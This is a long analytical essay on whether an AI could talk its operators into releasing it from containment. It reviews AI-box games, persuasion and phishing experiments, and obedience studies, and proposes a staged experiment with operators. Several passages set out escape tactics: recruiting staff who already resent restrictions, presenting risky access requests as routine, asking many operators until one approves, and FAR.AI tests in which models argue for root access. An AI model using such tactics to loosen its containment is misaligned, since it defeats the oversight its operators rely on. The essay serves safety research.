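Nothing bad happens to a gatekeeper who releases a pretend AI, which must make release more likely. The gatekeepers with the most to lose did best. In the five games where they stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars, only Carl Shulman let the AI out, and he later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. The money may not fully explain this, since people who bet more may also prepare more. Alexei said that he started thinking much harder about his defence once his own money was at risk. A real operator would have far more than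 $750 at stake, but would also have real reasons to say yes, since a real AI might be able to cure people.

The gatekeeper's isolation also favours the AI. A real operator can end the conversation, take time to think, test the AI's claims and ask a colleague. pinkgothic thought Tarwedge would make a great gatekeeper in real life because he would have time to step away and consult other people. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which a committee had to agree to the release, but said he didn't have time to run them. None of the games in the table tested that arrangement, although it is an obvious precaution.

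The volunteers for these games mostly come from a community that enjoys following strange arguments to their conclusions and worries about dangerous AI. Some might release the AI to draw attention to that danger. *about the ai box experiment* objects that the game establishes only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. Hal Finney, who was on the same mailing list in 2002, proposed that outsiders question gatekeepers in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how committed they were. Outside readers checked the logs of Tuxedage's win and pinkgothic's, which makes cheating less likely, but a reader can't tell from a log how much the gatekeeper cared about winning. The reviewer of pinkgothic's game also thought that the agreed scenario, in which competent engineers had built the AI, might have helped the AI slightly. Part of that game's log was reconstructed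 from memory because the gatekeeper's computer restarted during play.

Other features of the experiments make release less likely than it would be in reality. A gatekeeper knows that the whole conversation is an escape attempt, has only one job, and needs nothing from the AI, whereas a real operator has work to do, usually with the AI's help, and may not know which of its requests could help it escape. The ban on trickery, bribes and partial releases rules out most of the easier methods. An AI could also be more persuasive than human players such as Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, since AI systems have outperformed elite debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

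Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, so the games' results can't be adjusted to estimate how real operators would act. Some people still treat them as strong evidence in one direction or the other. Babcock and colleagues cited Yudkowsky's wins, and their replication by others, when they argued for limits on conversation with untrusted AIs, but they didn't mention his losses in that passage. Two readers of Datawitch's account, confident much as Tarwedge was before he played, offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get past them.

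The games refute the claim that no one would ever let the AI out. Some people who had resolved to refuse, and who could have won by typing "no" for two hours, gave in to another person who used only text. Pinkgothic's log is public, so the evidence doesn't rest entirely on secret conversations. But the games don't provide a usable estimate of how often either human players or real AIs would succeed.

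Researchers could have a language model play the AI against hundreds of gatekeepers, count every result and keep every log. The scale is feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues collected almost 19,000 conversations. As of December 2026, however, nobody seems to have published such a study. At least one hobbyist has had a language model play the gatekeeper, but that tests whether the model can resist persuasion, not whether people can.

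## Experiments on how far AI conversation changes opinions

Players of the AI-box game picked their own opponents and often didn't report the result. In a controlled experiment, researchers assign participants at random and count every conversation, so the results can show how far AI changes people's opinions. Most of these experiments measure an attitude effect, which is the change in people's stated opinions compared with a control group.

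Hackenburg and colleagues ran what is probably the hardest test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders. Their four studies, held between October 2025 and May 2026, involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three studies measured opinions, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

### How the opinion studies worked

Participants signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned about £12 an hour. Software paired each of them with a persuader, who argued by text for a fixed position on one of ten British policy issues. Participants could leave after two turns, but the typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Before and after the conversation, participants answered three questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers.

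People's answers can drift between two surveys even if nobody has argued with them, so the researchers had a control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. If the control group finished at 50 on average and similar people who had talked to a persuader finished at 60, the persuader's effect would be 10 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences on this scale. The analysis also adjusted for each person's starting opinion, the issue, and how many of these conversations they had already had.

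The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders came from four groups.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific recruits, with no test of skill | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | Came through four rounds of an online persuasion contest and competed for cash prizes | 5.6 pp |
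| 56 elite debaters | World championship competitors who chose their issues, researched them and practised for about 90 minutes, with £1,000 bonuses on offer | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically had 10,000 career conversations behind them, saw the issues a week ahead, and earned £140 an hour plus a chance at the tournament winners' prizes | 5.9 pp |

AI's lead is its effect minus the effect of the human group. In the first two studies, AI moved opinion by 13.9 percentage points on average, so the debaters achieved well over half as much. A comparison limited to the debaters' own study put AI's lead over them at 6.0 points. No individual human in those two studies did better than AI. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the human groups.

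In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. This suggests that the humans didn't lose because they were trying to beat a machine at reciting facts, though a 14-minute text chat with a stranger gives a good listener little to work with.

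AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand (5.4 percentage points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). These figures compare AI with humans, so they don't measure how much knowledge protects people from persuasion in general. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't expect well-informed staff to cancel out AI's advantage, although a survey participant's knowledge of a policy is very different from an engineer's knowledge of a system they built.

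### Earlier comparisons found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies that compared how persuasive text from language models and text from people were, and found almost no difference on average. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). But the results varied a lot between studies, with the models more persuasive than people in some cases and less persuasive in others.

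Two papers by overlapping teams compared AI conversation with other forms of persuasion and got different results. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, one group talked to a Claude model about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower university fees that American states charge their residents. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. The chat moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. AI had no advantage either when the researchers replaced the video with ordinary campaign advertisements and the model with a newer one.

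Later that year, some of the same researchers ran a similar experiment with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that AI raised the share of people supporting the university fees policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. An advertisement can't respond to objections, so it is easier to beat than a debater. However, the two papers used similar methods, so the models had probably improved.

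### Why AI was more persuasive

In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second study, the researchers gave the debaters help and slowed the AI down to test whether this difference in length and speed explained the result.

The debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their record, and see what the AI would have said at important moments. AI still beat them by 4.1 percentage points.

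Slowing the AI down was easy, since the software could simply hold back each reply. Keeping the replies short was harder, because models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers solved this by changing the requested length every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the average so far, and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's request was

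(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

They wanted an average of 51 words a reply. If the average halfway through had been 60, the formula would have set the requested length at 42. This constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words a reply, with a delay of 92 seconds. It was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, so limiting output might work as a safeguard. But it was still about as persuasive as the coached expert debaters.

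The researchers think the extra text mattered because it contained more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Participants rated the constrained AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned less from it by a similar amount. They also rated it lower on how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was, but by only about half as much, and they found it more human than the unrestricted AI.

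Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysis found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

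This evidence is strong but indirect. The constraint changed the speed, the length and the number of claims together, so nobody can be sure which of them caused the effect. The evidence also doesn't show why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. More claims also make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. Operators who know that long lists look impressive can discount them, but that won't help much if a single well-suited argument is enough to persuade them.

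In 2026, Chen and colleagues gave four models either a plain instruction to persuade or an instruction to use information, which had worked best in an earlier study. On average, the choice of instruction made no difference. Claude, Gemini and Grok did slightly better with the information instruction, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. This complicates the explanation based on claims but doesn't refute it, because a model told to use facts may still use them badly. A developer therefore can't assume that what makes one model persuasive will work for another.

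### Training a model to persuade

That earlier study was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. One aim was to find out whether developers, or anyone else who can modify a model, could deliberately make it more persuasive.

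The researchers used about 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made two freely available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's effect on opinions rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

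A much larger change came from OpenAI's own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 pp lower. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to make the model more persuasive. This may be more worrying than deliberate training for a company that relies on its staff to keep a model contained, because an ordinary update could unintentionally make the model better at persuading them.

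The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors may be a side effect of producing many claims quickly. If so, a developer can't rely on honesty training alone to limit persuasion, since a model that says only true things could still be very persuasive.

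The theoretical argument that an AI could persuade its operators to release it assumes that it would know them well and that smarter systems would persuade better. Two other findings bear on these assumptions. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 pp on average, and never more than 1 pp. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 pp. Neither result suggests that AI persuasion is becoming irresistible. But the model received only the person's opinion, their reasons for it and up to nine facts such as age and party, which is much less than an AI would know about an operator after working with them for a year.

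The researchers also estimated how far a model would move people's opinions if it used the best combination of everything they had tried. The estimate was 15.9 percentage points on average, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first three studies, and 2,782 rated the same issues again, most after about ten months. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero.

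The effect fades gradually. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. Chen and colleagues, using a different scale and issue, found that more than half remained after five weeks.

The fading of these opinion changes helps less with containment than with elections. A voter persuaded in March has until November to change their mind back, but a persuaded operator can approve a request the same afternoon. The participants also had one conversation about an issue, or at most a few, and nobody has tested whether repeated argument makes the effect last.

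### The case that people are hard to persuade

Political scientists have good reason to doubt large effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigning with nine of their own. The experiments covered letters, phone calls, advertisements and doorstep conversations. Their best estimate was that campaign contact has no effect on whom people vote for in a general election. Close to the election, contact persuaded about one voter in 800. Contact many months earlier often seemed to work when researchers asked people soon afterwards, but the effect had gone by election day.

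Their explanation is that voters in a general election have a party label to guide them and have already heard both sides. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on single proposals, where there is no party label to follow. An operator alone with an AI is probably more like a voter in those contests. There is no party line on whether a program should have access to a particular server, and the operator may hear only the AI's side. But company rules could partly guide the operator as a party label guides voters, and colleagues could supply the opposing case.

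Kalla and Broockman also noticed that some campaigns succeeded by running early experiments to find out which voters would respond, then concentrating on those voters. This took a lot of money and skill. An AI that talked to hundreds of staff might do this much more easily.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people have evolved "open vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms that check what others tell them against cues. These mechanisms make people wary of harmful beliefs but still allow good evidence to change their minds. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, he thinks even prestigious or charismatic people can't get others to believe whatever they say. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* quotes his view that people are "by default" inclined to resist new ideas.

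Mercier's theory fits part of the AI evidence quite well. If vigilance is open to good reasons, a persuader who offers more reasons should be more persuasive, and that is roughly what happened. The theory is harder to reconcile with participants' failure to notice which claims were false. They may have failed because they couldn't check the claims and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested vigilance more directly. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some got an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people soon learned whether their AI was reliable. They followed the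 reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable AI only 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Trust in the AI started high and fell only when people saw it make mistakes. The questions were hard, and people in an early trial got fewer than half of them right, so deferring to an adviser was reasonable. Still, an unwitting accomplice's situation would be more like this experiment than like a political debate. Operators who never find out whether the AI's earlier statements were true have little reason to become more careful.

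### Persuasion in everyday use

Most of these experiments make participants sit through an argument, which people using a chatbot don't have to do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to find out how much this matters. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It had instructions to oppose the user's view, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

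The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). In a ballot on the question, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, an effect the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

The hidden version failed partly because it seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. Four in ten users never encountered an argument about it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot. But people whose conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. Its remarks were also short, at about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open version. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

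The media researcher Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, likewise accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that it will swing elections soon. That seems right for elections, but an AI working inside a company is in a different position. Access and permissions come up all the time in its job, so it wouldn't need to wait for a chance to raise them. Like the chatbot, it would still have to choose between brief hints, which seem to do very little, and a sustained argument, which is much more effective but much easier to notice. Users rated the open conversation as a far more obvious attempt to persuade them.

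That choice may be less awkward in practice. The chatbot was instructed to be discreet and mention the subject at most once in a session, and its developers hadn't trained it specially to persuade. A system that pushed harder might change opinions more, but it would also leave more evidence in its logs.

### From paid volunteers to operators

All of these participants were volunteers, not trained staff being asked to break a rule. Operators would probably be harder to persuade, perhaps much harder, but none of these experiments measured the difference.

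Operators would know that they were talking to an AI, but that alone probably wouldn't protect them much. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. Knowing that the AI was trying to get released might help, but none of the experiments tested that.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people whom the listener already knows and trusts. A colleague who disagrees with the AI may therefore have more influence than an elite debater did. But an operator who has relied on the AI for a year also has a relationship with it, and we can't tell from the experiments which relationship would have more influence.

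The averages are also hard to apply because release may depend on one person. A 14-point increase would leave an operator who rates a request for network access at 10 out of 100 firmly against it, but would move one who starts at 45 to 59, which is in favour. The same average effect could therefore leave most of a team opposed and still change the answer of someone who was already wavering. That person might still not approve the request, since it is much easier to agree with something in a survey than to do it.

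## Experiments on whether AI conversation gets people to act

An operator who approves a network connection to get a project finished has loosened an AI's containment, even if they think it should stay contained. Coming to believe that the AI deserves more freedom doesn't loosen containment unless the operator acts on that belief. An AI that wants accomplices therefore needs a behaviour effect, meaning a change in what people do compared with a control group. Until recently, researchers studying AI persuasion had measured almost only attitudes.

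### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Software matched each participant with one of eight real petitions from campaign groups, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. An AI model then tried to get the participant to sign it in a text chat of about seven minutes. It was instructed not to reveal this aim. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

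The researchers counted only completed signatures. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and press the button. They could give up at any point.

AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The models, the instructions and some of the petitions changed in between, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive.

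The first experiment also included a tedious task, in which participants could click up to 100 times to earn money for the campaign group. People who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The clicking task was the only measure that demanded sustained effort, so its result is a reason for caution about whether AI conversation can get people to do more demanding things.

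The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, including stirring up emotion, getting people to plan when and how they would act, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. The most effective strategy, which let the model choose freely among the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. The least effective, which relied on facts about the issue, still raised it by 16.2 points. Training a model to avoid any one of these tactics would therefore probably do little to make it less persuasive.

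### Converting opponents and mobilising sympathisers

As in earlier research, facts were the best way to change opinions. In the first experiment, a model told to use facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with randomly chosen instructions. But the two approaches increased signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points.

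Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose together perfectly, was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

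These figures compare conditions, not individuals, so they don't show that people's opinions have nothing to do with what they sign. With only eight strategies, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, changing people's minds and getting them to act seem to work differently. The stronger evidence for this is that how much participants said they had learned correlated closely with the attitude effect in both experiments (0.87 and 0.85) but had no detectable relationship with signing.

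The effects on attitudes and behaviour also seem to occur in different people. The AI changed attitudes mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who already had. The researchers checked that this wasn't simply because supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale. But the analysis was exploratory, so other researchers need to repeat it.

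If the same is true inside a company, an AI looking for an accomplice would do better to find staff who already think the restrictions are excessive than to argue with the people who wrote them. Such staff may not be hard to find, since people complain about restrictions while they work, sometimes to the AI. The average change in attitude across a team could then be a poor measure of the danger, because the person most likely to act might not change their opinion at all.

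However, people who support a petition usually have no reason not to sign it, apart from the bother and a few unwanted emails. An engineer who dislikes a restriction still has a duty to respect it and could lose their job for breaking it. Seven minutes of encouragement may be enough to overcome inertia, but not a sense of duty or the fear of losing a job. The petition results apply more directly to outside campaigners, because an AI would want signatures and small donations from members of the public who sympathised with it. But it would first have to get their attention, whereas these participants were paid to chat.

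### Giving money away

In the last of their four studies comparing AI with skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, a slightly bigger commitment than a signature. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier studies, which they instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. After a text chat of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

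AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with a control group, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. AI got more people to donate and got larger donations from those who did. Participants rated AI higher than the canvassers at helping them plan their donation, building their commitment, and showing empathy.

People in the petition experiments could also donate, but AI raised the share of their bonus that they gave by only 4.9 percentage points. The AI in those conversations was asking for a signature, so the larger effect may come from asking for money directly, although the charity and the model were also different.

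About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision, and their effects did not detectably differ. The fading of persuasion matters little if releasing the AI takes a single act, but an accomplice who must keep dismissing alarms for months has to stay persuaded, so the AI would probably have to keep talking to them.

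### Requests from a familiar contact

Operators may know an AI for months before it asks for anything. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after a week of texting. They studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone by text message and then steer them into a fake investment. The 22 participants, mostly from a university, spent at least 15 minutes a day texting two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours' training, and the other was an AI instructed to deny being an AI.

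On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human 18%, a difference of about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so the apps' appeal may explain some of the difference. But participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages, and one described its companionship as "almost addictive". An operator would know the AI wasn't human, but might still come to like and rely on it.

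Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, used role-play to test something closer to a breach of duty than installing an app, which broke no rule. They had 240 online recruits play employees of an invented company, with access to both sensitive and harmless information. An AI posing as a person then phoned the recruits and got the sensitive information from 52% of them.

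Among participants who had received no warning about such calls, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. The secrets were invented, so losing them could hurt nobody, and this probably made people in every group less careful. That affects the overall rate more than the difference between groups, so the warnings probably did help. Even so, a third of the people given the strongest warning disclosed sensitive information to an AI that is now more than two years old.

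### Phishing tests on real employees

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or entering a password. Many organisations send harmless ones to their own staff as training, which lets researchers study real employees at work.

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on about 9,000 staff and student workers at a large public university. Emails written by AI were as effective as those written by communications professionals, including when they seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor. People who had entered their passwords mentioned the sender's identity and how relevant and urgent the message seemed.

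Unlike those emails, the ones tested in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) were written for particular individuals. AI looked up employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig, and wrote each of them an email. The test covered 7,741 people.

| Type of email | People targeted | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
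| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

Personalisation seems to have more than doubled the click rate, but its benefit may be smaller than the table suggests, because everyone who got a personalised email had information about themselves online and most of the people who got generic emails did not. In the small groups of people with an online profile who received generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked.

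The human writer, a senior security researcher, did much better than AI after spending just seven minutes on each email. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, says that the team used only simple models that run on local computers, and that the staff had received training and a warning. Stronger models might well match the human writer. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for a control email, although the experiment had only 101 participants.

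More information about a person didn't make the AI's emails more effective either. At TU Braunschweig, people with the most information online were significantly less likely to click than those with less. Czybik and colleagues found signs that the models wrote more vaguely when they had more material to summarise, so the result may reflect a weakness of small models rather than a general limit on personalisation.

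Clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than releasing an AI. These emails also worked by disguising the sender, which is harder for an AI to do when its operator knows what it is. But the AI could disguise a risky request as a routine one and try this on several people. If each of 20 operators independently had a 10% chance of approving such a request, the chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

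### How far people follow an authority

Phishing works on people who don't realise they are doing anything wrong, whereas obedience experiments test whether people will do something that seems plainly wrong because an authority tells them to. An AI has no formal authority over its operators, but people who have seen it be right many times may start to defer to it.

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Whenever another person made a mistake, they had to give him what they believed was an electric shock, increasing in steps to 450 volts. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known versions, 62.5% to 65% of participants continued to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found an overall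 rate of 43.6%, though the rate varied greatly with the situation.

| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, victim screaming next door | 25 of 40 |
| Someone else gave the shocks and the participant only read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter left after telling the participant to continue | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
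| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow participants, both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chose the voltage without orders | 1 of 40 |

Obedience fell sharply when the authority was absent or when other people refused, which is encouraging for containment. The result for people who only read out the questions is more worrying, because many accomplices would be in a similar position, approving one step and leaving the AI or a colleague to do the rest.

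Critics have since questioned the dramatic version of Milgram's findings. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) draws on archival research to argue that Milgram adjusted his procedure until most people complied, and that he edited his teaching film to play down those who resisted. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real. If these criticisms are right, the experiment overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone on command.

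Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they stopped feeling responsible and saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter, but *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes this explanation as increasingly unconvincing. *Engaged followership and toxic science* argues that people can do harm for the sake of science because they see science as essential to human progress. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* offers some support for this. In its experiment, which used shocks set to the participant's own pain threshold, people who had followed the orders gave the good of the research as a reason in 31 of 70 cases. On this view, an AI would achieve more by making operators feel that they were working together on something important than by telling them what to do.

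Nurses have professional training and written rules, so they resemble operators more closely than Milgram's volunteers do. In an experiment Charles Hofling published in 1966, a stranger calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty and told them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug (really a harmless placebo) whose label gave a maximum of 10 mg. Hospital rules didn't allow orders by phone, and the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them.

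When a separate group of 33 nurses and student nurses read about the situation, 31 said they would refuse. The comparison isn't exact, because this group was mostly students and came from another hospital, but their confidence resembles the overconfidence of gatekeepers in the AI-box games.

The nurses later said doctors often gave orders by phone and became annoyed if anyone refused. An AI can't make an operator's working life difficult in the same way. But about half of the nurses who complied hadn't noticed the overdose, and the others had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. Operators could make either mistake with an AI they had learned to trust, even if they weren't afraid of it.

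In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with a familiar drug, the name of a doctor the nurses knew, and colleagues they could consult. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Because all three conditions changed at once, nobody can tell which one made the difference. But having colleagues nearby isn't always enough. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave the wrong drug order to 48 emergency teams, and half of them followed it. Members of those teams were less likely to challenge one another.

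### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested whether an AI can get vetted staff to break a serious security rule. People who signed petitions or gave to charity weren't breaking any rule, the phone experiment used invented secrets, and the phishing tests measured brief lapses by ordinary university staff. AI companies may have run more relevant tests on their own staff without publishing them.

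Phishing tests are a better model for these experiments than the older obedience studies. At TU Braunschweig, the administration and staff committee had approved the phishing training, employees knew that fake emails were coming but not when, and the researchers explained everything afterwards. By contrast, Hofling's nurses never agreed to take part, and *Shock Treatment* concludes that ethical concerns now make it impossible to repeat Milgram's study.

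An ethical experiment could work in a similar way. Operators would volunteer for several months of work that might include staged security tests. They would do ordinary tasks with an AI in a sealed copy of their usual system, under a clear rule such as never granting network access without a second person's approval. The system would record any attempt to grant access, but the attempt wouldn't actually connect the AI to the network.

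Researchers would then randomly assign the operators to four groups. In the first, the AI would never ask for access. In the second, it would openly argue for access and explain why it wanted it. In the third, it would present access as a routine part of the task, and in the fourth, a human colleague would make the same request. The group that received no request would show how often people break the rule anyway, and the group with a human colleague would show whether AI is more dangerous than a persuasive co-worker. Half of each group could have a colleague available to consult, which would isolate the effect of one of the three changes that Rank and Jacobson made together.

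The researchers should record whether people reported the request as well as whether they granted it. They should also ask everyone beforehand what they expected to do, then compare each person's prediction with what they did. An independent ethics board would need the power to stop the experiment. Managers should never see individual results, because people could otherwise lose their jobs for taking part. For safety, the researchers could publish the success rates but not the messages that worked.

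The main practical difficulty is finding enough people. If 2% of operators broke the rule without persuasion and 10% did so with it, each group would need about 140 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few developers have that many people in suitable jobs, so several would probably have to run the experiment together.

The warnings in the phone experiment suggest that volunteers who know tests are coming would be more careful than usual. This would be less of a problem if the developer also planned to warn its real operators. The results would still apply only to the models tested, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment when a noticeably more persuasive model appeared.

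## What deployed models have tried, and who has taken their side

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results show how well a model can persuade people but not whether it would try without instructions. Evidence on whether it would try comes from safety tests, simulations and a few incidents involving real people. There is also a public record of people who took a model's side, including an engineer whose job was to test it.

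### Arguing for access on request

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things when told to, using a method described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The tested model is told to persuade a user, played by another model, of one of 600 statements. The user starts out firmly unconvinced, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The third model's verdicts matched those of human raters 84% of the time. A hundred of the statements concern undermining human control, such as "You should grant me root access to the system", where root access means complete control of a computer.

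Of the ten models in the first round, only Claude models refused any of the requests about undermining human control. In an update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tested three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for violent crimes any more, but they refused only 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Developers can evidently train a model not to argue for something, but they seem to have put much less effort into stopping models from arguing for access than into stopping them from inciting murder, perhaps because a request for root access is often innocent.

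Google made Gemini 2.5 less willing to argue for extreme positions after hearing about FAR.AI's results. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reported a drop of over 50 percentage points between earlier versions and the latest one. The next generation, Gemini 3 Pro, lost that gain and complied with almost everything, including requests to promote violent crime. FAR.AI doesn't seem to have published results for more recent models such as Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

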